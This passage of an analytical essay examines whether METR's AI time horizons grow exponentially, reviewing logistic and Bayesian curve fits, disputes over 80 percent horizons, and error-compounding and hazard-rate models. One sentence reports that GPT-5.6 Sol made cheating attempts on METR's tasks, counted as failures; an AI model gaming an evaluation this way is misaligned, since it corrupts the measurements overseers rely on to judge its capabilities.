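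A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling must fit the time horizons about as well as an exponential does. METR therefore goes too far when it says on its tracker page that the logistic curve is a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing.

### A logistic curve that turns in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve anyway. They took METR's horizons on the original suite for 15 models that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Their curve is

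h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling and σ the logistic function. Its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, falls on 6 June 2025, more than five months before the newest model in the data. Ge and colleagues present this as a contradiction of the METR paper, which they say put the inflection far in the future. The appendix they cite makes only the weaker claim that nobody can predict a plateau from such data.

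They also propose an explanation for why growth has looked exponential. Their second model splits a system's horizon into two parts and multiplies them:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)).

Here b is the quality of the base model, and r is the quality of its reasoning, meaning its training to work through a problem in steps before answering. The reasoning term counts only for models with this training. Both are logistic curves. In the fit, b inflects on 21 November 2024 and r on 6 June 2026.

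On this account, progress came at first from more data and larger models, until further scaling became too expensive. Progress then came mainly from reasoning, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues multiply the two parts because reasoning can't work without a strong base model and makes a strong one much more useful.

They prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of several equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially. The growth rate drops by an equal amount as each component levels off, and after the last inflection the product is almost flat. For example, if three components would each double every 12 months on their own, the product doubles every 4 months at first, then every 6, then every 12, and then stops growing.

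The doubling time in the theorem gets longer, whereas METR's has become shorter. The fitted model avoids this conflict because its formula includes a "1 +" that the theorem leaves out. The "1 +" keeps the reasoning factor close to 1 until reasoning becomes useful, so growth can speed up at that point. But if a new factor of this kind appeared each time the last one levelled off, the product of these factors could keep growing exponentially. Whether growth ends soon therefore depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. Ge and colleagues agree, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

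The machine-learning conference ICML lists a later version under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The body of the February version is more cautious than its abstract or the new title. It calls continued exponential improvement plausible and says the data alone cannot rule out either view.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The table also lists the quantity each fit was meant to optimise and the square root of each mean squared error, which is the size of a typical miss.

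| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Squared error in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two logistic curves | Likelihood of the task results | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two splines (flexible curves) | Likelihood of the task results | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
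| Product of two exponentials | Likelihood of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the lowest error, but it is also the only one fitted to the quantity in the table. The product of two exponentials, in the last row, becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to a different quantity. The errors in the table therefore depend on how each curve was fitted as well as on its shape.

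Squared error in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Suppose a curve is 20 percent too low for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose horizons on METR's current suite are 3.5 and 214 minutes. It misses GPT-4 by 0.7 minutes and GPT-5 by 43 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 miss counts about 3,700 times as much. On the original suite, which Ge and colleagues used, the two horizons are closer together and the ratio is about 650. When errors are measured in logarithms, the two misses count equally.

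The earliest models hardly affect a fit in minutes, which is in effect a fit to the models since late 2024. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of 5 minutes instead of 2 seconds would be wrong by a factor of 150, but the error in minutes would be no larger than the logistic curve's typical error.

Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. For both GPT-4 and GPT-5, the upper end of METR's 95 percent interval is a little over four times the lower end, but in minutes GPT-5's interval is almost 70 times as wide as GPT-4's. Least squares works best when all the points are about equally uncertain. When the horizons are in minutes, it gives the most weight to the points METR measured least precisely. With intervals this wide, a typical miss of 5 minutes is not evidence that the curve matches the true trend.

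One reason to concentrate on recent models is that GPT-2 may have little to do with how today's systems improve. But one can still fit the logarithms and leave out the old models, as METR does for its doubling times since 2023 and 2024.

Ge and colleagues concede much of this in their limitations section. They write that the comparison "is not fair" because the curves are fitted to optimise different things, and that they test every curve on the same data they fitted it to. Their own models also have more constants than METR's line. The table is therefore weak evidence for a plateau.

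### The logistic curve against later measurements

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so a fitted curve gives a definite prediction. The table of errors puts an upper limit on this ceiling. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models gives a total squared error of about 411, so the curve can't miss any one model by more than √411, or about 20 minutes. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. The curve was at 157 minutes or less on that date and lower still at the inflection two months earlier, so its ceiling is below about 5.3 hours. If the curve misses GPT-5 by only its typical 5 minutes, the ceiling is below 4.8 hours.

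METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the date on the paper. The model's estimated horizon on the original suite was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95 percent interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This estimate is roughly at the curve's ceiling, although the interval also includes much lower values.

The measurements from 2026 are above the ceiling of 5.3 hours, but they come from Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a different task suite. The change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 56 percent, and the same increase would raise the ceiling to about 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is above the adjusted ceiling too, but the lower end of its interval is 5 hours.

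Comparing horizons within the new suite avoids the conversion. A logistic curve less than doubles after its inflection. GPT-5 came out after the supposed inflection and has a horizon of 214 minutes on the new suite. Opus 4.6, released six months later, has a horizon 3.4 times as long, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview has one at least 4.5 times as long. The GPT-5 figure predates METR's correction of March 2026. Applying the correction would probably lower that figure and raise both ratios further above the logistic curve's limit of two.

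The most sceptical estimate for Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks and corrects for noise in the human times, was 5 hours and 20 minutes. That is 1.5 times GPT-5's horizon, which the logistic curve could just about fit. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours even with its cheating attempts counted as failures, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week on METR's newest suite, according to second-hand figures. These results are not fully independent, because some errors affect every model on a suite. Still, it is very unlikely that all the estimates are too high by as much as the curve requires, so we can reject its June 2025 inflection point and its 5-hour ceiling.

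The product of two logistic curves has done somewhat better, because it puts the inflection for reasoning a year later. Ge and colleagues report that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Starting from 59 minutes in February 2025, a doubling time of 212 days gives roughly 5 hours by then. Reasoning would be about halfway to its ceiling at that point and base models more than halfway to theirs, so the product could at most quadruple, to about 20 hours. The reported horizon of a work week already exceeds this, but it is a weak test because it is second-hand and comes from a different suite.

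METR's original line didn't predict the 2026 horizons well either. Extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 3 hours for February 2026, a quarter of the value measured for Opus 4.6. Extrapolating with the 104-day doubling time for models from 2024, which Kwa and colleagues had warned against, gives about 10 hours. An exponential has fit the data so far, but only with a shorter doubling time than the paper's main estimate.

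None of this rules out a logistic curve with a higher ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the curve at 12 hours is 12 percent below the exponential it first followed. That is 0.18 of a doubling, or about three and a half weeks of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is 3.7 doublings wide, so a gap that small could easily go undetected. Even at 40 hours, the curve would be only three months behind the exponential.

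Ge and colleagues are therefore right that the time horizons can't rule out a plateau soon. But their fit put the ceiling too low, as S-curves fitted to early data usually do.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compares shapes under a single method of fitting. Where METR first estimates the horizons and then fits a line to them, Moss estimates everything together, using item response theory. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human time but also has a random part, since two tasks of the same length need not be equally hard. The ability of AI models follows one of four curves over time:

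- Linear, with two constants. Ability is on the scale of the logarithm of human time, so this is exponential growth of the horizon.
- Quadratic, with three constants, which here makes the doubling time shrink steadily.
- A power law, also with three, which can bend either way.
- A saturating S-curve, with four.

The last curve is an S-curve in ability, so its growth can speed up first and slow down later, even on a logarithmic scale. In the curve from Ge and colleagues, the time horizon measured in minutes levels off, so growth on a logarithmic scale slows from the start.

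The method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the constants before seeing the results, and updates it with the data. This produces a 95 percent credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model and the prior are right.

All four shapes fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well. Moss scores them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how much probability a model would give to each result if it were fitted to all the others. The total scores differ by at most about 6 points on a natural-logarithm scale. The forecasts differ much more. The table gives the dates at which each shape predicts that the 50 percent horizon will reach one month and 125 years. Moss takes the 125-year threshold from the forecasting group AI Futures.

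| Shape of ability | One month: mean and 95 percent interval | 125 years: mean and 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
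| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear shape gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The linear and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart for the shorter threshold and more than two and a half years apart for the longer one. Each interval is calculated as if its own shape were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape to use. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even on that assumption, because the model treats the human times as exact.

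Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it. The fitted power law bends upwards, which is some evidence against slowing growth. But the saturating curve fits as well as the others, so this evidence depends on the family of curves one chooses.

Time Horizon 1.1 has no results for the earliest models, and a METR researcher replied that most of the four shapes probably wouldn't fit the trend back to GPT-2. Moss then combined both suites and refitted the curves. The four curves' scores now differed by at most about 3 points, but none of the curves follows the longer series well, because they are smooth and the series has a visible kink. Moss suggests that two straight lines joined at about the release of o1 would look better, but hasn't fitted them.

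### The dispute over 80 percent horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Moss began by distinguishing two meanings of "80 percent success". The typical horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which its success rate averages 80 percent across randomly chosen tasks of that length, including unusually easy and hard ones.

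Suppose a model has a typical 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes, and its odds of success halve when a task gets twice as long. Its typical 80 percent horizon is then 15 minutes. Now suppose that half the tasks of any length are as hard as average tasks ten times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks a tenth as long. For tasks recorded at 15 minutes, the model succeeds on 98 percent of the easy half but only 29 percent of the hard half, an average of 63 percent. The average reaches 80 percent only when tasks are as short as about 4 minutes. The 50 percent horizon stays at 60 minutes, because at that length the success rate is as far above 50 percent on the easy tasks as it is below 50 percent on the hard ones.

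The gap is even larger with the variation Moss estimated. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80 percent horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15. The choice of definition changes Moss's forecasts for 80 percent success by 10 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the growth curve. With linear growth, for example, the forecast date for a one-month horizon is February 2029 under the typical definition and October 2030 under the marginal one.

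The marginal definition is the useful one for predicting how a model will do on an arbitrary task. The METR researcher objected that METR's figures are already close to it. METR fits its logistic curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard together, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80 percent horizon. Moss's model removes that variation first, so it has to average over it at the end. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as typical, but maintained that the figure matches neither definition exactly.

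A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. For recent AI models, the statistician's 80 percent horizons were about twice METR's figures instead of a tenth of them. The statistician suspected that the two Bayesian models treat human times differently. Moss uses one value for the spread in difficulty across all tasks, including those for which METR has only a researcher's estimate of the human time. An error in such an estimate makes a task look unusually easy or hard for its length, which exaggerates the spread and shortens the marginal horizon.

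This explanation seems likely given how inaccurate the estimates are, and it leaves little support for the claim that METR's figures are ten times too long. Two careful statistical models that use the same definition still give estimates that differ by a factor of about 20. At 80 percent success, the estimates depend more on assumptions about noise in the human times than on the AI models' results.

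### What held-out data could decide

Cross-validation can compare curves fairly, but the result depends on what data the analyst leaves out. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) divide METR's data into five parts, fit their models to four, predict the fifth, and repeat for each part. They use this test to choose between curves relating success to task length. None of these fits uses release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their test could improve every horizon estimate on the chart without favouring any trend through them.

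The scores that Moss uses have a related weakness. When one result is left out, the same model's results on many other tasks remain, and they are enough to estimate its ability quite well whatever the trend over time. A curve could therefore score well on this test and still forecast badly.

To compare trends, an analyst has to leave out the newest models entirely. The analyst would fit each curve to the models released before some date, write down a forecast with an error band, and check it against the later models. One such check was enough to reject the logistic curve with a ceiling of about 5 hours. Separating the linear curve from the quadratic one would take longer. When the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, the linear one is still ten months, or 2.3 doublings, behind. That gap is a factor of 5, which is smaller than the interval for Opus 4.6 alone.

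METR could detect such a gap by measuring several models on a suite with enough long tasks, provided it also reran some older models on that suite. Otherwise, an upward bend could come from the new tasks instead of the new models. A plateau forecast is easier to test once someone names a ceiling, since horizons well above that ceiling would refute it. New data could not contradict a claim that growth will level off at some unspecified point.

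The forecasters would also have to agree on an error measure beforehand. If they scored the forecasts in minutes, the result would depend on the one or two models with the longest horizons, which METR measures least precisely.

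## Whether equal steps on the time-horizon axis are equal gains

On a logarithmic scale, the step from 3 to 30 minutes is as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so anyone who draws a trend through METR's time horizons on such a scale counts the two as equal progress. Whether they are equal depends on how the time a person needs for a task relates to how hard the task is for an AI model.

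### Raw scores and horizons

On METR's original suite, o3 scored 66 percent across all tasks, GPT-5 scored 70 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent. Yet Opus 4.5 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. Judged by scores alone, months of heavy investment might seem to have produced a gain of only nine points from o3 to Opus 4.5. Over the whole series, raw scores rise roughly in a straight line on an ordinary chart, more steeply since about 2024. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more points.

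This follows from the lengths of the tasks. Suppose a suite has tasks spread evenly over the logarithm of human time, from 1 second to 30 hours. That range is a factor of 108,000, or 16.7 doublings, so each doubling contains 6 percent of the tasks. Now take a crude model that succeeds on every task shorter than its horizon h and fails on every longer one. If h doubles, the model can do another 6 percent of the tasks. With h in seconds,

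score = log₂ h / 16.7, and so h = 2^(16.7 · score).

A score that rises steadily therefore gives a horizon that grows exponentially. This roughly holds even though real models don't switch from success to failure at a single task length. The logistic curve is symmetric around its 50 percent point, so failures on tasks shorter than the horizon offset successes on longer ones.

The cancelling stops working when the horizon gets close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. A small increase in the horizon raises the score at a rate, in points per doubling, of 6 times the difference between the model's success rates on the shortest and longest tasks. For a curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, those success rates are almost 100 percent and 37 percent, so the score rises by only about 3.8 points per doubling. The same small difference in score therefore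 changes the horizon more for the newest models than for older ones.

METR's time horizons grew exponentially because METR chose tasks whose lengths span several orders of magnitude and models' scores on them kept rising. METR controlled the choice of tasks but not the scores, and if the scores had stopped rising for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing too. One critic recovered the trend from overall accuracy alone, using the same slope of 0.7 for every model, and suggested that the exponential follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. But a straight line through success rates against log time also gives exponential growth, so the result doesn't depend on the logistic shape.

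Raw scores aren't a better scale for progress, because they depend on the mix of tasks. If METR added a hundred one-second tasks that every recent model can do, the models' scores would all rise and the differences between them would shrink, but their time horizons would hardly change. The horizon's weakness is that it relies on the assumption that the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty evenly along the whole axis.

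### A nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which could bend but never fall. Their simpler statistical model is

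ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t),

where p is the probability of success, t the task's human time, α the AI model's ability and β a slope that all the AI models share. The spline f converts human time into difficulty. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI model. Here all 26 share one spline, so every result helps to determine its shape.

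The second statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies randomly around f. This accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. When an AI model tried a task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent. Several failures on the same task are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures.

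The fitted spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes.

Suppose, for example, that each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty in the flat stretch, from 3 to 30 minutes, and 1 unit elsewhere, and that each unit halves the odds of success. A model with a 3-minute horizon would then succeed on 39 percent of 30-minute tasks, and a modest improvement, to 50 percent, would multiply its horizon by ten. A model with a 30-minute horizon would succeed on only 9 percent of 5-hour tasks, so it would have to improve far more to multiply its horizon by ten again.

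Nguyen and Fithian compared two spline models' predictions for left-out tasks with those of a logistic curve with a shared slope, the method that predicted best when METR (2026) compared several. Both spline models did better in all 12 comparisons, which combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores measured how good the predicted probabilities were in general, and the other two tested the 50 and 80 percent horizons directly.

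The agreement of all twelve comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same results. Most of the improvement comes from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most models the difference is within the noise. Still, the flat stretch changes some horizons a great deal, and a few of the new estimates for models in the 2-to-15-minute range lie outside METR's 95 percent intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached a horizon of about an hour by early 2025, so the flat stretch affects the history of GPT-4 and its successors much more than the growth since early 2025.

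Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of ability, the α in the formula. They shifted and stretched the abilities to best fit the logarithms of METR's horizons, and the two agreed with an R² of 0.996. A high R² is expected, since both come from the same test results, but METR's horizons were visibly closer to these abilities than to the horizons from the spline model.

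This is probably because an AI model's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, most of which lies outside the flat stretch. METR's formula can't represent the flat stretch, so it gives a measure of overall ability expressed in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think this number may be useful but shouldn't be called a time horizon if the relationship really bends.

Equal steps on METR's chart are equal gains in one sense. If the logistic curves share a slope, every doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on each task by the same factor. If the slope is 0.6, that factor is about 1.5, which raises a 50 percent success rate to 60 percent. The choice to measure gains in odds, however, comes from the logistic function.

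Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, a pattern they call "entirely empirical". They find that the time humans take on a task predicts its difficulty well across the whole suite. They assume that the tasks are representative, that the human times are accurate, and that a single number can describe an AI model's ability.

Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattened again, a small improvement could move the horizon from days to weeks, while a steep rise would make real progress look like a plateau. METR's newest suite has much longer tasks than the old one, so the relationship between time and difficulty needs checking again.

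### Does the exponential describe people?

Some critics accept the straight line between difficulty and log time, but argue that the exponential comes from the people METR timed. In their view, the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets more difficult for that person:

t = c · e^(d − a).

Here d is the task's difficulty, a the person's ability and c a constant. Suppose an AI model of ability A succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals A. Its horizon is then

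h = c · e^(A − a).

If AI ability (A) rises by the same amount every year, the time horizon (h) grows exponentially. On this account, AI has improved at a steady rate, and the curve bends upwards because harder tasks take people disproportionately longer.

Research on human testing gives this some support. The times people take to answer a test question usually follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. In a common statistical model, the logarithm of the time depends on the question's difficulty minus the person's ability. In METR's own timings, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues, but few people would call the maintainers 5 to 18 times as capable.

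The exponential could also arise because large tasks are made up of smaller ones. Suppose a task at each level of complexity consists of three tasks from the level below. A task five levels up then takes 3⁵, or 243, times as long. If AI models master one more level each year, their time horizon triples each year, and their yearly progress could be described as either a tripling or one more level.

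The critics compare two successive versions of Claude. METR's corrected estimates put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added 426 minutes' worth of capability, more than the 293 minutes' worth that all AI research had achieved up to Opus 4.5. The critics find this absurd and conclude that capability can't be proportional to the horizon. Multiplying every horizon by a constant, or adding a constant to each, doesn't avoid the problem, because the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would still be larger than all the earlier gains combined.

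The estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, and the version based on private tasks and corrected for noise was only 320 minutes. But the argument holds without that pair. The horizon grew by about 210 minutes from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with only 3.5 minutes before GPT-4.

However, any quantity that more than doubles has this property. When a savings account doubles, it gains as much as it ever held, and nobody finds that absurd because the last dollar buys as much as the first. The example therefore shows that most people don't think of minutes of horizon as equal units of capability, but not that they are right. Our impressions of brightness and loudness are roughly logarithmic, and our impressions of ability might be too. But if so, the same would have to apply to people, and a child who goes from learning multiplication tables to earning a doctorate in mathematics would have become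 many thousands of times more capable.

Defenders of the horizon reply that the link between human time and AI success is an empirical finding, since AI models could have failed equally often at short and long tasks. In METR's original data, the models' average success rate fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time. The slope is almost the same without the very short tasks, although the points then scatter much more widely. The link is weak or absent for some other kinds of tasks. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI found no correlation between success and price on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. When METR tried its method on video understanding, the correlation between success and human time was low.

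This is a good reply to the charge that the trend is true by definition, but it doesn't answer the critics' main objection. They agree that horizons have grown exponentially and deny that a horizon twice as long means twice the capability, which a correlation with the logarithm of human time can't settle.

### Hours as a measure of value

The best argument for taking the horizon at face value is economic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that employers often pay for work by the hour. The length of task an AI system can complete may therefore be a better guide to its value than its accuracy on short questions. An hour has the same price at the beginning of a project as at the end, so hours, like dollars, have a roughly constant value.

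The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, not the amount of work it does. A system with a one-hour horizon can already attempt any number of one-hour tasks. When its horizon doubles, it improves mainly on tasks around one or two hours long, and the value of that improvement depends on how much paid work consists of such tasks. Each doubling would open up the same amount of work only if work were spread evenly over the logarithm of task length. The tasks in METR's suite are spread roughly this way, but paid work may not be.

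Long projects also need people to step in when the system fails. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because each intervention may take longer. Suppose a system with a one-hour horizon needs 16 interventions during a long project, and one with a two-hour horizon needs 8. The second system writes more code before each failure and fails in more complicated ways. If each intervention therefore takes 1.7 times as long, the total effort falls by only 15 percent, from 16 units to 13.6.

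The few existing measurements are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's value is proportional to its time horizon. METR's studies found that AI slowed software engineers by about 20 percent when horizons were about one hour, and tentatively that it sped them up by about 20 percent when horizons were about five hours. Willingness to pay would be a more direct measure of economic value, but it also reflects competition, marketing and how easily companies can put a system to use. Some work also can't sensibly be measured in hours. For example, there is no fair estimate of how many hours an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity.

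### How small improvements compound

There is also a way for horizons to grow exponentially that has nothing to do with how people experience difficulty. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it, small gains in reliability allow much longer tasks. Let p be the probability of getting a step right. The probability of getting n steps right is pⁿ, and setting this to one half gives the 50 percent length

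n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, the task length n at which it succeeds half the time is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising the accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes this length about ten times as great. When mistakes are rare, n is close to 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

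The same progress can therefore look like a plateau or like exponential growth.

| 50 percent length | Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 93.3% | |
| 20 steps | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| 40 steps | 98.3% | 1.7 points |
| 80 steps | 99.1% | 0.9 points |
| 160 steps | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

If each row is one year, progress appears to fade on a chart of accuracy, even though length keeps doubling at a steady rate. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns", by Sinha and colleagues, takes its name from this apparent slowdown. Under this mechanism, equal steps on the horizon axis correspond to equal percentage cuts in the error rate.

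The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. If it had kept a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

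Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models had more text to keep track of. To look for another cause, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Some of the growth in task length in 2025 may therefore have come from removing this weakness, which the formula does not include.

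Repairing mistakes would matter at least as much. If a model gets 99 percent of steps right and then catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempts are no more accurate. Some engineers reject the assumption that one uncorrected error ruins the whole task. They compare software to a house that people keep extending, where an agent is useful as long as it fixes more than it breaks. For such work, there may be no fixed length at which success becomes unlikely.

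### A half-life for AI agents

The compounding formula needs a count of steps, which METR's tasks don't have. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead. In his model, an AI agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. With a 50 percent horizon of T, its success rate on a task of length t is

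S = 2^(−t/T),

the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. A task twice as long squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work has only a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work, which is why it can't simply do a one-day task twice.

The model has one constant and METR's curve has two, so in the model a single measured horizon determines all the others. The 80 percent horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of an hour would have an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of 52 seconds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error. He also drew his curves over METR's for six agents.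 Judged by eye, his fitted about as well as METR's overall, better for some agents and worse for others, but he didn't carry out a formal test.

In METR's data, people's success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half the tasks that take 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would complete only about 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figure combines results from people of different ability.

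Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machines. In it, the success rate is

S = e^(−(t/λ)^κ),

where λ sets the time scale and κ sets how the failure rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, failures become less likely the further an agent has come. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate.

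With the 50 percent horizon held at one hour, lowering κ from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on four-hour tasks from 6 to 20 percent but shortens the 99 percent horizon from 52 seconds to 3. The data don't show whether the Weibull curve or METR's is better. Hamilton compared the two for 14 AI models, and each fitted better for seven. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives 99 percent horizons only a twentieth as long as METR's. Someone who needs 99 percent reliability can therefore learn very little from a curve fitted to success rates near 50 percent.

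### Longer tasks or harder ones

The falling failure rate may result from averaging across easier and harder tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the rest. It then completes 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, the two-hour figure would be 20 percent. The agent does better than that because nearly all its successes are on the easier half. The combined curve makes the agent look as if it becomes more reliable during a task, although its failure rate is constant on each one. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

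Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the two explanations can't be told apart using curves like METR's, but might be using repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant during each task and an agent succeeds with probability p, its chance of succeeding twice is p², which is also its chance of succeeding once on a similar task of twice the length. The curve for two successes in a row should therefore be the ordinary success curve shifted by one doubling of task length. The shift should be larger if the failure rate falls during a task, and smaller if it rises.

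In METR's data, the typical shift for the best AI models was about half a doubling or less. With a shift of half a doubling, doubling a task's length raises the success rate to the fourth power instead of squaring it, so 80 percent becomes 41 percent instead of 64. Zhao found no clear evidence for any of the AI models that the failure rate falls during a task, and for the five best models in METR's original data, the evidence pointed to a rising rate.

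This conclusion assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising failure rate disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks for which METR had measured human times. These results therefore give reason to doubt that failure rates fall during a task, but don't establish that the rates rise.

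Even a clear result could have two explanations. Mistakes may build up during a task, as they did when language models saw their own errors in the running total, or tasks that take people longer may also contain harder steps. If longer tasks only have more steps of the same kind, doubling the horizon means roughly halving the error rate per step, whether the model starts at ten minutes or ten hours. If the steps also get harder, the same doubling may require a larger improvement at one length than at another. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test AI models repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping the task after a quarter, a half and all of the work, but METR's suite has each task at only one length.

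## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single number based on its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Unlike METR's method, it doesn't require measuring how long a person takes to do each task. The best score has risen from about 126 for GPT-4 to 174 in November 2026. Plotted on an ordinary axis rather than a logarithmic one, the rise since late 2024 is close to a straight line. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in 2024.

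### From benchmark scores to one scale

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models score near zero on it, strong ones score near 100 percent, and neither score reveals how weak or strong they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken both. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

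where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α its discrimination and σ the logistic function. This is the curve of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

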